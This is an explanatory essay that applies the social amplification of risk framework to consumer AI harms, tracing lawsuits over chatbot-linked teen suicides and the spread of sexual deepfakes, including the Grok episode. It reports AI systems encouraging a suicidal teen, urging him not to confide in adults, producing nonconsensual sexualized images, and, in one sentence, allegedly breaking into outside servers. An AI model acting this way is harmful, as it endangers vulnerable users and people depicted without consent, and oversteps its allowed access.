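# Why some consumer AI harms cause outrage and others go unnoticed: the social amplification and attenuation of risk

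## What the social amplification of risk framework says

The social amplification of risk is the process by which a society comes to worry more, or less, about a hazard as people and institutions pass on information about it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) named the process and proposed a framework for studying it. Its main claim was that hazards interact with psychology, institutions and culture, and that this interaction can push public concern far above or below the level that a technical assessment would suggest. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews later research, which has applied the framework to vaccine refusal, the American opioid crisis and fracking. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, including Yao and Xi (2026), who used it in *Where Risk Travels* to study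 how 811 users of generative AI in mainland China perceive hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact.

AI products can injure, defraud or humiliate people. Some of these harms lead to front-page stories, lawsuits and new laws, while others get almost no attention. The social amplification of risk framework was a response to similarly uneven reactions to the harms of older technologies, and most of the terms people now use to discuss this unevenness come from it.

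### The puzzle of uneven concern

Technical risk analysis usually defines a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. By this definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people is equal to one certain death. Most people do not treat the two as equal. They also care whether they took the risk voluntarily, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. Psychologists had documented these preferences by the 1980s, but Kasperson and colleagues thought that no existing theory explained why events that experts rated as minor could cause massive public reactions, or why some hazards that experts rated as serious caused little concern.

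Indoor radon was one of their examples of a risk that causes little public concern. Radon is an invisible, odorless radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Health Risk of Radon* estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, with an uncertainty range of 8,000 to 45,000. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 American adults, 75% had not tested their homes and 55% were not concerned, the ASCO Post reported in *Radon gas exposure may be linked to increased incidence of lung cancer*. In Ireland, where radon accounts for more than half of the population's radiation dose, awareness of the gas fell from 82% in 2020 to 71% in 2025, according to the Irish EPA's *People's awareness levels of radon and associated health risks is declining* (2026). The Irish respondents worried more about nuclear facilities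 abroad than about radon.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of the opposite pattern. On March 28, 1979, the plant lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators, and a relief valve that should have closed stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that the reactor was losing cooling water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, about two million people in the area received an average dose of roughly 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray, and investigators detected no effects on the health of workers or the public.

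Yet Kasperson and colleagues judged that few accidents in American history had cost society as much. The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Counting only deaths and injuries would have missed nearly all of these effects.

### From signal to response

The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives signals from a source, strengthens some, weakens or drops others, and sends a new set to the next receiver. In the framework, the source is a risk event, such as an accident, a lawsuit or a published finding, that shows a hazard at work and sends out signals about it. An amplification station is any person, group or institution that receives signals about a risk, alters them and passes them on. Scientists, public agencies,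 news media, activist organizations and circles of friends all act as stations, and each may strengthen or weaken the signals it receives. Amplification is the strengthening of signals about a risk, and of the response to it, as they pass through society, and attenuation is the weakening of both.

Kasperson and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people at each station go through a similar sequence. They filter the available information, since nobody can take in more than a fraction of it. They decode what is left and draw inferences from it, often with mental shortcuts. They attach values to it, so a report about a valve becomes a question about who should have maintained it. They compare their interpretation with those of people around them. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and they act, alone or in groups. A newspaper or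 an agency alters a signal when it receives it and again when it rewrites it for its own audience, so the signal can gain or lose strength twice at the same station.

People who pass on a message about a hazard often change its inferences, value judgments or symbols rather than its facts. In a message about Three Mile Island, the statement that people nearby received 1 millirem of radiation is factual. The claim that such a dose endangers nobody is an inference from it, and whether the dose is acceptable is a value judgment made against some standard. The word "nuclear" adds symbolism through whatever it brings to mind. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing such symbols was the most powerful single way to change a message, and a broadcaster can do it without misreporting any numbers.

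Scientists and regulators also filter information about risks. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that was also present in emissions from leaded gasoline. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater, where public anxiety was high, although it knew that the gasoline emissions were a significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about the food and water from the start but nothing about the emissions. Public concern had already shaped the expert assessment that later observers might have used as a neutral baseline.

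The volume of information is one of four attributes that affect how much a risk is amplified. Repeated stories, accurate or not, draw attention to one problem and away from others, and they revive memories of earlier accidents. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the mass of coverage of Three Mile Island defined the issue as well as reporting it. Balanced coverage may not help much, because it is unclear whether reassuring statements can cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

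Dispute among experts also amplifies public concern, because it suggests that nobody really understands the hazard and makes official spokespeople less credible. Dramatization works more directly. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports circulated that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow off the reactor's head and release radioactive material. The bubble could not explode, because the vessel held no oxygen, but experts established this only after the reports had frightened people near the plant and around the world. The remaining attribute is symbolic connotation. Many people associate nuclear energy with a mushroom cloud, for example, and solar power with feelings of warmth. Researchers used these four categories for three decades without examining them closely, as Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in the 2022 review.

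The public then interprets the information, and the 1988 paper describes four response mechanisms at this stage. The first combines heuristics and values. Heuristics are mental shortcuts that let people judge risks without studying each one, though they sometimes introduce bias, and values determine which risks matter to people. Another mechanism is relations within and between social groups. Once a hazard becomes an issue in a political campaign or a conflict between groups, partisans publicize it, attach their own interpretations and recruit supporters. Their positions then become entrenched, and later evidence may not change them.

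The third mechanism, signal value, matters most for new hazards. Signal value is what people infer about a hazard from an event, beyond the damage it did, such as that nobody controls the hazard. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public believes it understands railways. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause wide alarm if people read it as evidence that the managers do not understand the system and that worse will follow. At Three Mile Island, operators had misread the state of their own reactor for hours, so people who drew conclusions about the industry's competence had a real basis for them, even though the radiation dose was tiny.

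Official reassurances can also carry signal value. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators who announce that a contaminant in drinking water poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Even if the statement is accurate, the audience may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who drink the water.

Stigma is the fourth mechanism. A place, product or technology acquires such a bad image that people avoid it, much as they avoid members of a stigmatized group. For example, the name alone of Love Canal, a New York State neighborhood that stood on buried chemical waste, came to evoke pollution. This avoidance can depress sales and property values. In 1988 it was still unclear how far it extended and how long it would last.

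### Ripple effects

The behavior that follows has ripple effects, which are consequences beyond the direct harm, such as lawsuits, new rules, lost sales or lost trust. Kasperson and colleagues compared them to the rings that spread when a stone drops into a pond. The innermost ring holds the direct victims, the next one the responsible company or agency, and the outer ones the rest of the industry and sometimes unrelated technologies. Three Mile Island may have reached the outermost ring, since the paper suggests that it increased public concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. People notice and respond to each round of effects, which can start another round of amplification. Kasperson (2012) wrote in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that events people dread or poorly understand are especially likely to spread in this way, and that distrust of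 the responsible institutions adds to the effect.

Ripple effects can also raise or lower the physical risk itself. After Three Mile Island, the industry overhauled the training of reactor operators and improved control-room instruments, and the NRC stationed at least two inspectors near every plant. The agency believes these changes significantly improved reactor safety, though it is not a neutral judge. Kasperson and colleagues count the stricter rules among the accident's costs. They also note that operators worldwide began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, even though those are by far the riskiest phases of operation. The outcry over an accident that caused no detectable injury may have prevented later accidents, but some of the precautions may have added danger.

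### Attenuation

Attenuation happens at the same stations and through the same steps. For example, a scientist plays down a finding, an editor decides not to cover it, and a friend dismisses it. The 1988 paper lists well-documented hazards that aroused little public interest, including radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances sometimes present in peanut butter. Personal experience can be one cause. A driver who has made thousands of trips without a crash learns from each one that driving is safe. People can't learn about radon from experience, because it causes no immediate symptoms and any resulting cancer usually appears 5 to 25 years after exposure, according to the EPA's *What are the health effects from exposure to radon?* There is also no accident at a particular time and place to send out a signal, so the stations have little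 to pass on. Hazards can escape notice for other reasons too, among them the difficulty of recognizing that one has been harmed.

Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation indispensable because people meet far more risks in a day than they could think about. It becomes a problem when the neglected hazard is large and preventable. In the opioid crisis, a muted public response to growing warning signs before 2011 allowed the problem to expand into a national emergency, according to a study summarized in the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues. Attenuation is just as common as amplification, but most research on the framework concerns amplification, which produces articles and hearings that researchers can count.

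### Whether there is a "true" risk

In Kasperson and colleagues' view, public concern is part of what determines how large a risk is. They rejected the idea that experts know the size of a risk and society then exaggerates or understates it. There is, they wrote, "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk", because risk has meaning only in relation to how people think about the world. They also argued that conventional analysis underestimates the total losses from some events because it leaves out indirect ones, such as bankrupt utilities and lost trust. A society that reacts strongly to an event like Three Mile Island may therefore be correcting the experts' estimate.

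The claim is hard to reconcile with the puzzle that opened the paper. Describing radon as an attenuated risk requires a measure of its danger that does not depend on how people feel about it, and the paper took this measure from technical experts. McComas, quoted in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, eases the difficulty by reading the framework as an attempt to treat risk as both an objective event and a social construct. That position is more workable than a flat denial of any "true" risk, because it allows an investigator to compare deaths or money lost with public reaction without assuming that any mismatch is the public's mistake. Some critics object that the framework still favors the experts' view, and others that nobody can test it.

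### The framework and social media

The 1988 paper assumed a world of newspapers, broadcasters and conversation. In the 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues added social media platforms and influencers to the list of stations and observed that ripples can now reach a global audience within minutes. They also noted that platforms use algorithms to decide which posts many people see and profit from material that provokes moral outrage, so part of the amplification no longer results from anyone's judgment about a risk. They wondered whether this process should still be called "social". Wardman and Löfstedt, whose argument appears in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, caution that the wider spread of a message need not mean greater amplification of the risk. One study in the 2022 review found that social media amplified a risk for some audiences and attenuated it for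 others.

Users of AI products now act as stations for one another. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes online posts in which people send each other to shared discussions to find out what others think of a danger. It also describes how separate worries grow through repetition into broad predictions, such as that chatbots will "kill traditional websites". Because the posts come only from people who choose to write about their concerns, they show how concern circulates among those people but not how common it is among users who never post.

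### Consumer AI harm and how to measure it

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues compiled from academic literature and research reports, contains more than 1,600 entries in seven domains, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). Consumer AI harm is a much narrower category. It means an injury, loss or violation that a member of the public suffers through an AI product or service, whether they use it themselves or someone else uses it on them. It includes harms from chatbots, image generators and driverless taxis (including injuries to pedestrians), AI-assisted fraud, and automated decisions about consumers, such as an insurer's refusal of a claim. It excludes job losses, military uses and the possibility that AI systems escape human control.

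Comparing these harms requires a measure of their size. The burden of harm is the total damage a hazard does in a population over a period, in a stated unit such as deaths, money or people affected. Exposure is the number of people a hazard could reach, whether or not it hurts them. The two can differ greatly. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has vast exposure, but a particular fault in it may do a lot of harm, a little or none. Safety effort is the money, staff, testing, product changes, law and enforcement that companies and governments spend on preventing a harm.

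The attention ratio connects coverage with burden. It is a harm's share of coverage divided by its share of the burden, within a stated set of harms:

attention ratio = (share of coverage) ÷ (share of burden)

Suppose a set contains only two harms. One causes 10% of the financial losses and receives 60% of the news articles, so its ratio of coverage to damage is 6. The other causes 90% of the losses and receives 40% of the articles, so its ratio is about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that coverage was proportional to damage. The ratio depends heavily on the unit of damage, and also on which harms are in the set. A harm that kills many people but causes little financial loss will look neglected if damage is measured in deaths and overexposed if it is measured in money. The ratio has no finite value when the damage is zero, as it would be for Three Mile Island if measured in deaths. A high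 ratio does not prove that the coverage was excessive, because an event that did little damage may still have revealed that the people in charge of a dangerous system did not know what it was doing, as the stuck valve at Three Mile Island did.

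## How chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes became public scandals

Two consumer AI harms became public scandals between 2024 and 2026. One was the suicides of people, several of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. The other was sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images that show real people naked or in sexual scenes without their consent. Specialists knew about both hazards years before most of the public did, and attention rose suddenly after particular risk events.

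### Deaths linked to chatbots

Google's engineers were worrying about suicidal users before ChatGPT was released. In February 2020 the company announced Meena, a humanlike chatbot, but delayed its release for safety checks. In *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, Barron (2025) interviewed former employees who had worked on Meena. They recalled that early versions answered direct requests for dangerous information about suicide, which the team fixed. It was harder to make the model respond as a person would to the hints and metaphors that depressed people often use. The project's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such situations. Google gave the project a low priority in 2021 and said publicly only that the chatbot was not yet safe and reliable enough.

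In the framework's terms, Google was an amplification station that received detailed information about the risk and passed on little of it. This attenuation did no direct harm, since Google kept the product off the market. But Thoppilan soon left with the lead engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app let people talk to chatbots that played celebrities, fictional characters or stock figures such as a therapist. One question later disputed in court was whether the company's managers understood the risk to users.

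Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His parents had seen that something was wrong, so they checked his phone, restricted his screen time and sent him to a therapist, who recommended less social media. None of them asked about Character.AI, because they did not know to look for it. The first person to draw attention to the app was a sheriff's detective, who called his mother, Megan Garcia, the day after his death and told her it was the last thing he had open on his phone.

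Garcia, a lawyer, spent two months recovering her son's conversations through an account linked to her own, and she found a journal in which he had written about one of the chatbots as if it were a real person. She sent everything to another lawyer, who filed a wrongful-death suit in October 2024, eight months after Setzer died. It was the first suit in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death. Word of the harm might not have spread beyond his family if Garcia had been unable to open his account or had not seen a legal claim in what she found there.

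Reporters took the story to a national audience. *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (Roose, 2024) described the case in *The New York Times* on October 23, and the Associated Press covered it the same week in a story that ABC News published as *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. Both articles open with the boy taking out his phone to message the chatbot shortly before his death. The lawsuit included the dialogue, so the reporters could dramatize the story by quoting it.

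Garcia alleged that Character.AI had sold a defective product, and that sexualized and depressive conversations with its humanlike chatbots led her son into addictive and life-threatening behavior. She asked for damages and changes to the product's design.

Barron found that when Setzer typed words such as "suicide", the chatbots tried to dissuade him, and one in a therapist role suggested that he contact family, friends or a hotline. When he wrote obliquely about "coming home" to the character he loved, the replies encouraged him. This is the weakness that the Meena engineers had described. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told senators that the chatbot never told her son that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. She did not mention the therapist character's advice. Someone who heard only her testimony might infer that the product did not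 respond to suicidal statements, but Barron's reading suggests that it responded to explicit ones and missed indirect ones.

Other parents had previously sued the musician Ozzy Osbourne and the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and Mortal Kombat over deaths, and all of them lost in American courts. Barron says such cases are difficult because plaintiffs must connect the design of a product made of words and images to a death, and because the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover most such content. Character.AI relied on the same protections.

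On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. According to a report republished by the Free Speech Center, her refusal to treat the output as speech applied only "at this stage", and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

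The ruling had signal value for lawyers, however, because it indicated that similar cases could survive a motion to dismiss. Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would lead more plaintiffs' lawyers to sue.

#### From Character.AI to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *The New York Times* and NBC News reported the suit first (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The law firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation group, represented the parents. The group's director, Meetali Jain, was also one of Garcia's lawyers. The public had associated this hazard with a niche companion app, but now it involved ChatGPT, which many readers used themselves.

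The complaint again contained extensive quotations. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* described it as a detailed account of months of conversations. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had urged their son not to confide in adults and had presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam" (quoted in Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*).

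OpenAI responded on November 25, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers used the same chat history as the parents. They said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and they cited his own statements that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both sides could support their case with real passages, so readers' views of the record depended partly on which passages they saw.

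Legislators and regulators became involved in September 2025, and on September 15 the families of other minors filed three more suits against Character.AI in Colorado and New York, which Law360 lists under *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her death became widely known only when her parents sued, almost two years later.

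Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee the next day. She said Character.AI had claimed that her son's final messages were confidential "trade secrets", so her lawyers had read them but she had not been allowed to. The company thus withheld part of the record while the lawsuit publicized the rest. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the same month.

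Many teenagers were already using AI companions by then. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly.

#### The Character.AI settlement

In October 2025, Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The five cases included the suicides of two teenagers (Kang, 2026, *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits*).

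The parties had agreed only "in principle" and did not disclose the terms. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The judge had scheduled a trial for November 2026. By settling, the families gave up the chance for a jury to hear the evidence about causation and what the company knew.

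The agreement could both raise and lower public concern. JURIST called it a landmark, and people who knew nothing of its terms could read it as a sign that the claims had merit, although companies also settle to avoid costs and publicity. Nearly a week later, the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that had represented the families and publicized their accusations, joined Character.AI in a reassuring statement that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety.

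Public officials kept pressing the issue. The day after the settlement filing, the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) filed its own complaint against Character.AI's maker and objected that the restriction on open-ended chats applied only to users who reported being under 18. Calvert (2026) pointed out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the settlement did not resolve the free-speech question or the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. Causation still had to be determined case by case, because many factors influence a suicide.

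#### The suits of 2026

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company and Altman of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. His 83-page complaint linked ChatGPT to mass shootings as well as suicides. A week later, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI.

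Uthmeier presented the case at a press conference, which the Associated Press covered in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). He said OpenAI had "chosen profit over public safety", a value judgment that spread more easily than the details of his complaint. Florida asked for civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, among other changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had denied wrongdoing in earlier suits.

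By then journalists were covering each new lawsuit as part of a series. On June 11 CBS News published *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, about a mother's suit over her daughter's death. The same day Washenko (2026) published *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, and the word "another" reminded readers of the earlier deaths. Law firms publicized the cases too. Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit against Character.AI on August 13 and invited other families to contact the firm.

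In September Uthmeier asked the court for an emergency order to restrict ChatGPT in Florida, citing both harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into outside servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The request was part of the suit he had brought in June, and his separate investigation of the company had expanded to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). A chatbot's replies to a distressed teenager and an AI system's intrusion into a server are different hazards with different causes. Uthmeier used both to argue that the company had lost control of its technology, a claim with high signal value.

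Character.AI entered bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and began looking for a buyer. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Dupré (2026) also reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits may have been only one cause. Even so, the bankruptcy resembles the ripple effects that the Three Mile Island accident had on the plant's utility.

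Four days later Tech Justice Law (2026), as the litigation group now called itself, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerned Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His father alleged that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced the boy that he could not live a good life. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, were recovering from what their lawyers called AI-induced psychosis. The lawyers expected all three cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that already combined several suits over ChatGPT.

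The November suit against Google did not concern a death either. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina alleged that she had planned her suicide with the help of AI features in Google's search engine on a school-issued laptop. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app but not search. In March the school's monitoring software flagged a document she wrote, the school alerted her parents, and her father intervened, according to AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Google said it was reviewing the claims and that its AI search mode includes safeguards against self-harm.

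In the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers went further, alleging that Google's executives knew the Gemini model they released in December 2025 was the company's most dangerous yet. No court had tested that claim when the lawyers published it. They also sued under California's new law on companion chatbots, which had followed the earlier scandals.

### Sexual images made without consent

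In June 2019 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on DeepNude, an app then on sale that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating, and other developers built similar "nudify" tools. The company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online that year and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Many showed actresses and musicians.

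Nudify tools also put women with no public profile at risk, since a user needed only one ordinary photograph. In 2020 Sensity, the security company formerly called Deeptrace, investigated a nudify bot on the messaging app Telegram. It found that users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women by the end of July. This count was a minimum because it excluded images that users kept to themselves. In a poll of the bot's users, most said they wanted pictures of women they knew. Sensity sold deepfake detection, so it had a commercial reason to study the problem, but nobody else had attempted a comparable count of that bot.

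Use of the tools grew. Graphika, a social media analysis company, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023. That figure shows the size of the market, but not the number of victims, because some visitors made no images and others made many.

In September 2023, more than 20 schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had circulated fake nudes of them. One girl's mother, a doctor with a large Instagram following, posted a video that helped bring the case to national attention. A few weeks later, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey discovered that classmates had made similar images, and one of the girls began campaigning with her mother for new laws. Parents helped publicize both cases, as Garcia later did in Florida, but the stories remained about particular schools.

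#### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, users of X (formerly Twitter) spread sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. *The Verge* reported that one post received more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. 404 Media traced images to a Telegram group whose members had used a Microsoft image generator, among other tools. Swift's fans also acted as a station by reporting the images and flooding the site with unrelated posts about her to push the fakes out of search results.

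Officials and X responded within days. On January 26, the White House press secretary called the images alarming and urged Congress to act. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name the next day, and a group of senators introduced a bill by the end of the month. The figure reporters repeated, 45 million, was the number of times one post had appeared on people's screens, not the number of images or of people hurt by such images.

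The operators of nudify sites also drew attention. In August 2024 David Chiu, the city attorney of San Francisco, sued the people behind 16 of the sites, which his office said had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Officials had taken little action against the sites before then, although their business depended on the same abuse that had shocked the public in January.

#### The Grok episode

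Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late December 2025, many users began replying to women's photographs and publicly asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the pictures in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see them. Earlier nudify tools had delivered their images privately, but on X anyone could see the abuse as it happened, and researchers could count it.

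Reporters and researchers produced four estimates, which differ in method and in what they include. Reuters watched the site for ten minutes on January 2, 2026, recorded 102 requests to edit people into bikinis, and found that Grok fully complied with at least 21. A few days later, independent researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of Grok's output and estimated that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. Bloomberg published the estimate.

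*The New York Times* calculated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the 11 days from December 29. About 65% were sexualized, which implies roughly 3 million sexualized images overall. About 0.5% appeared to show children in a sexualized way, which implies about 23,000 such images.

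The 3 million figure is an estimate of images, and the number of people Grok undressed is unknown. The group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudity. It did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures that Grok generated from text. The group was also an opponent of Musk, whose company had sued it in 2023. But the newspaper had no such history and still arrived at a figure well above a million, so the scale is fairly certain.

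Authorities acted much faster than they had against the older tools. By January 9 Musk had restricted Grok's image tools after what Nolan called a wave of deepfakes of women and children. Indonesia blocked access to Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14. That day X said it would prevent Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced. The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26. These investigations and emergency measures were not findings that the company had broken the law.

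### What changed before attention rose

The four events that drew the most attention had different features at the moment when the public noticed them.

| Risk event | Victims at the center of the story | Famous victim | Company named | Record that others could quote or count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer suit, October 2024 | One | No | Character.AI and Google | Chat records and a journal |
| Raine suit, August 2025 | One | No | OpenAI | Months of chat records |
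| Swift images, January 2024 | One | Yes | X | A post with a public view count |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Very many, number unknown | Not essential to the story | xAI and X | Public requests and images |

A rise in the number of victims can explain the timing only in the Grok case. Sensity's count of 105,000 female victims in 2020 drew far less reaction than the images of one singer. Peralta's was the first death later linked to Character.AI in court, but the public learned about Setzer's first because his mother sued first.

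Fame clearly mattered in the outrage over the Swift deepfakes, but it cannot explain the reaction to the deaths of Setzer and Raine, who were unknown outside their communities. Their families had a written record that reporters could quote and courts could examine, which the women in Sensity's count mostly lacked. Victims of nudify tools often cannot identify who made an image, and news organizations cannot print it.

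Each of the four events involved a well-known company that reporters could ask for comment, lawyers could sue, and regulators had some authority over. The makers of nudify sites, by contrast, often conceal their identities. Public interest can still fade when a product is named, as it did soon after a detailed exposé of DeepNude in 2019.

People who think vivid cases distort priorities can point to how much followed from one teenager's last messages or one celebrity's images. Those who think outrage carries information can reply that the Setzer case exposed a weakness Google's engineers had identified years earlier, and that Grok showed a major platform openly doing what obscure sites had done in private. Others emphasize who promoted the stories. The same two legal organizations brought many of the chatbot suits, and a campaign group produced the largest count of Grok's images.

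These facts are compatible with one another, and four scandals are too few to tell the explanations apart. The scandals are also a biased sample, because each was chosen for having attracted attention. An investigator would need to compare them with harms that the public ignored even though there was a large company behind them and a written record of what happened.

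## Fraud, automated refusals and wrong advice as less visible harms

Criminals clone voices to defraud people, companies let software turn down applicants and patients, and chatbots give wrong medical advice. Journalists have covered all of these harms, some heavily, so the public has at least heard of them. Individual cases are much harder to find. Many victims never learn that AI was involved, few complain, and hardly anybody adds up the damage.

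### Why some hazards stay hidden

Roger and Jeanne Kasperson proposed five types of hidden hazard in "Hidden Hazards", a chapter of *Acceptable evidence* (Mayo and Hollander, 1991). Global elusive hazards build up slowly across many countries, and their effects are scattered and long delayed. With acid rain, for example, power plants in one country damaged lakes and forests in another. Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values lead people to excuse the damage or exalt the benefits. Handgun deaths in the United States are an example, since many Americans weigh them against a right they prize. Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society, such as migrant farmworkers who handle pesticides, and people at the center rarely see these hazards.

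The Kaspersons classed amplified hazards as hidden because conventional risk assessments miss most of their damage, which comes mainly from ripple effects, as it did at Three Mile Island. Value-threatening hazards come from technologies that change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond, as genetic screening might.

These types overlap. A poor tenant rejected by a screening program faces a marginal hazard, and also an ideological one if people assume that software is impartial. But the typology concerns hazards that whole societies overlook, and it does not explain why a victim might not notice that she has been harmed.

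Research on physically invisible hazards is more helpful here. *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards* (Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel, 2021) studied six incidents involving radon, mold, asbestos or gas leaks in Norwegian municipalities. People who cannot sense a hazard have to rely on others to tell them about it, so their judgment of the risk depends heavily on whom they trust. Even a direct warning may not be enough. The paper cites research in which people learned that their homes had high radon levels and understood the danger, but few fixed the problem.

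Sometimes the information exists but never reaches anyone who could use it. *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten* (Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén, 2011) classifies such cases by whether access to the information was restricted and whether the loss was deliberate. A company may conceal what it knows. A specialist may be willing to share a finding but lack the time, money or skill to explain it. An agency may reject public information because it considers the matter someone else's job. The paper, which is about chemical risks, gives the example of consumer safety authorities that disregard ecological effects while environmental authorities disregard effects on people.

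#### Institutional attenuation

Officials whose job is to control a risk can also become less aware of it, or less convinced that the rules about it matter. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) uses the term "institutional attenuation" for the processes inside institutions that cause this. Rothstein studied inspectors in three British cases. Most earlier research on risk perception had contrasted a mistaken public with well-informed experts, and inspectors fall between the two.

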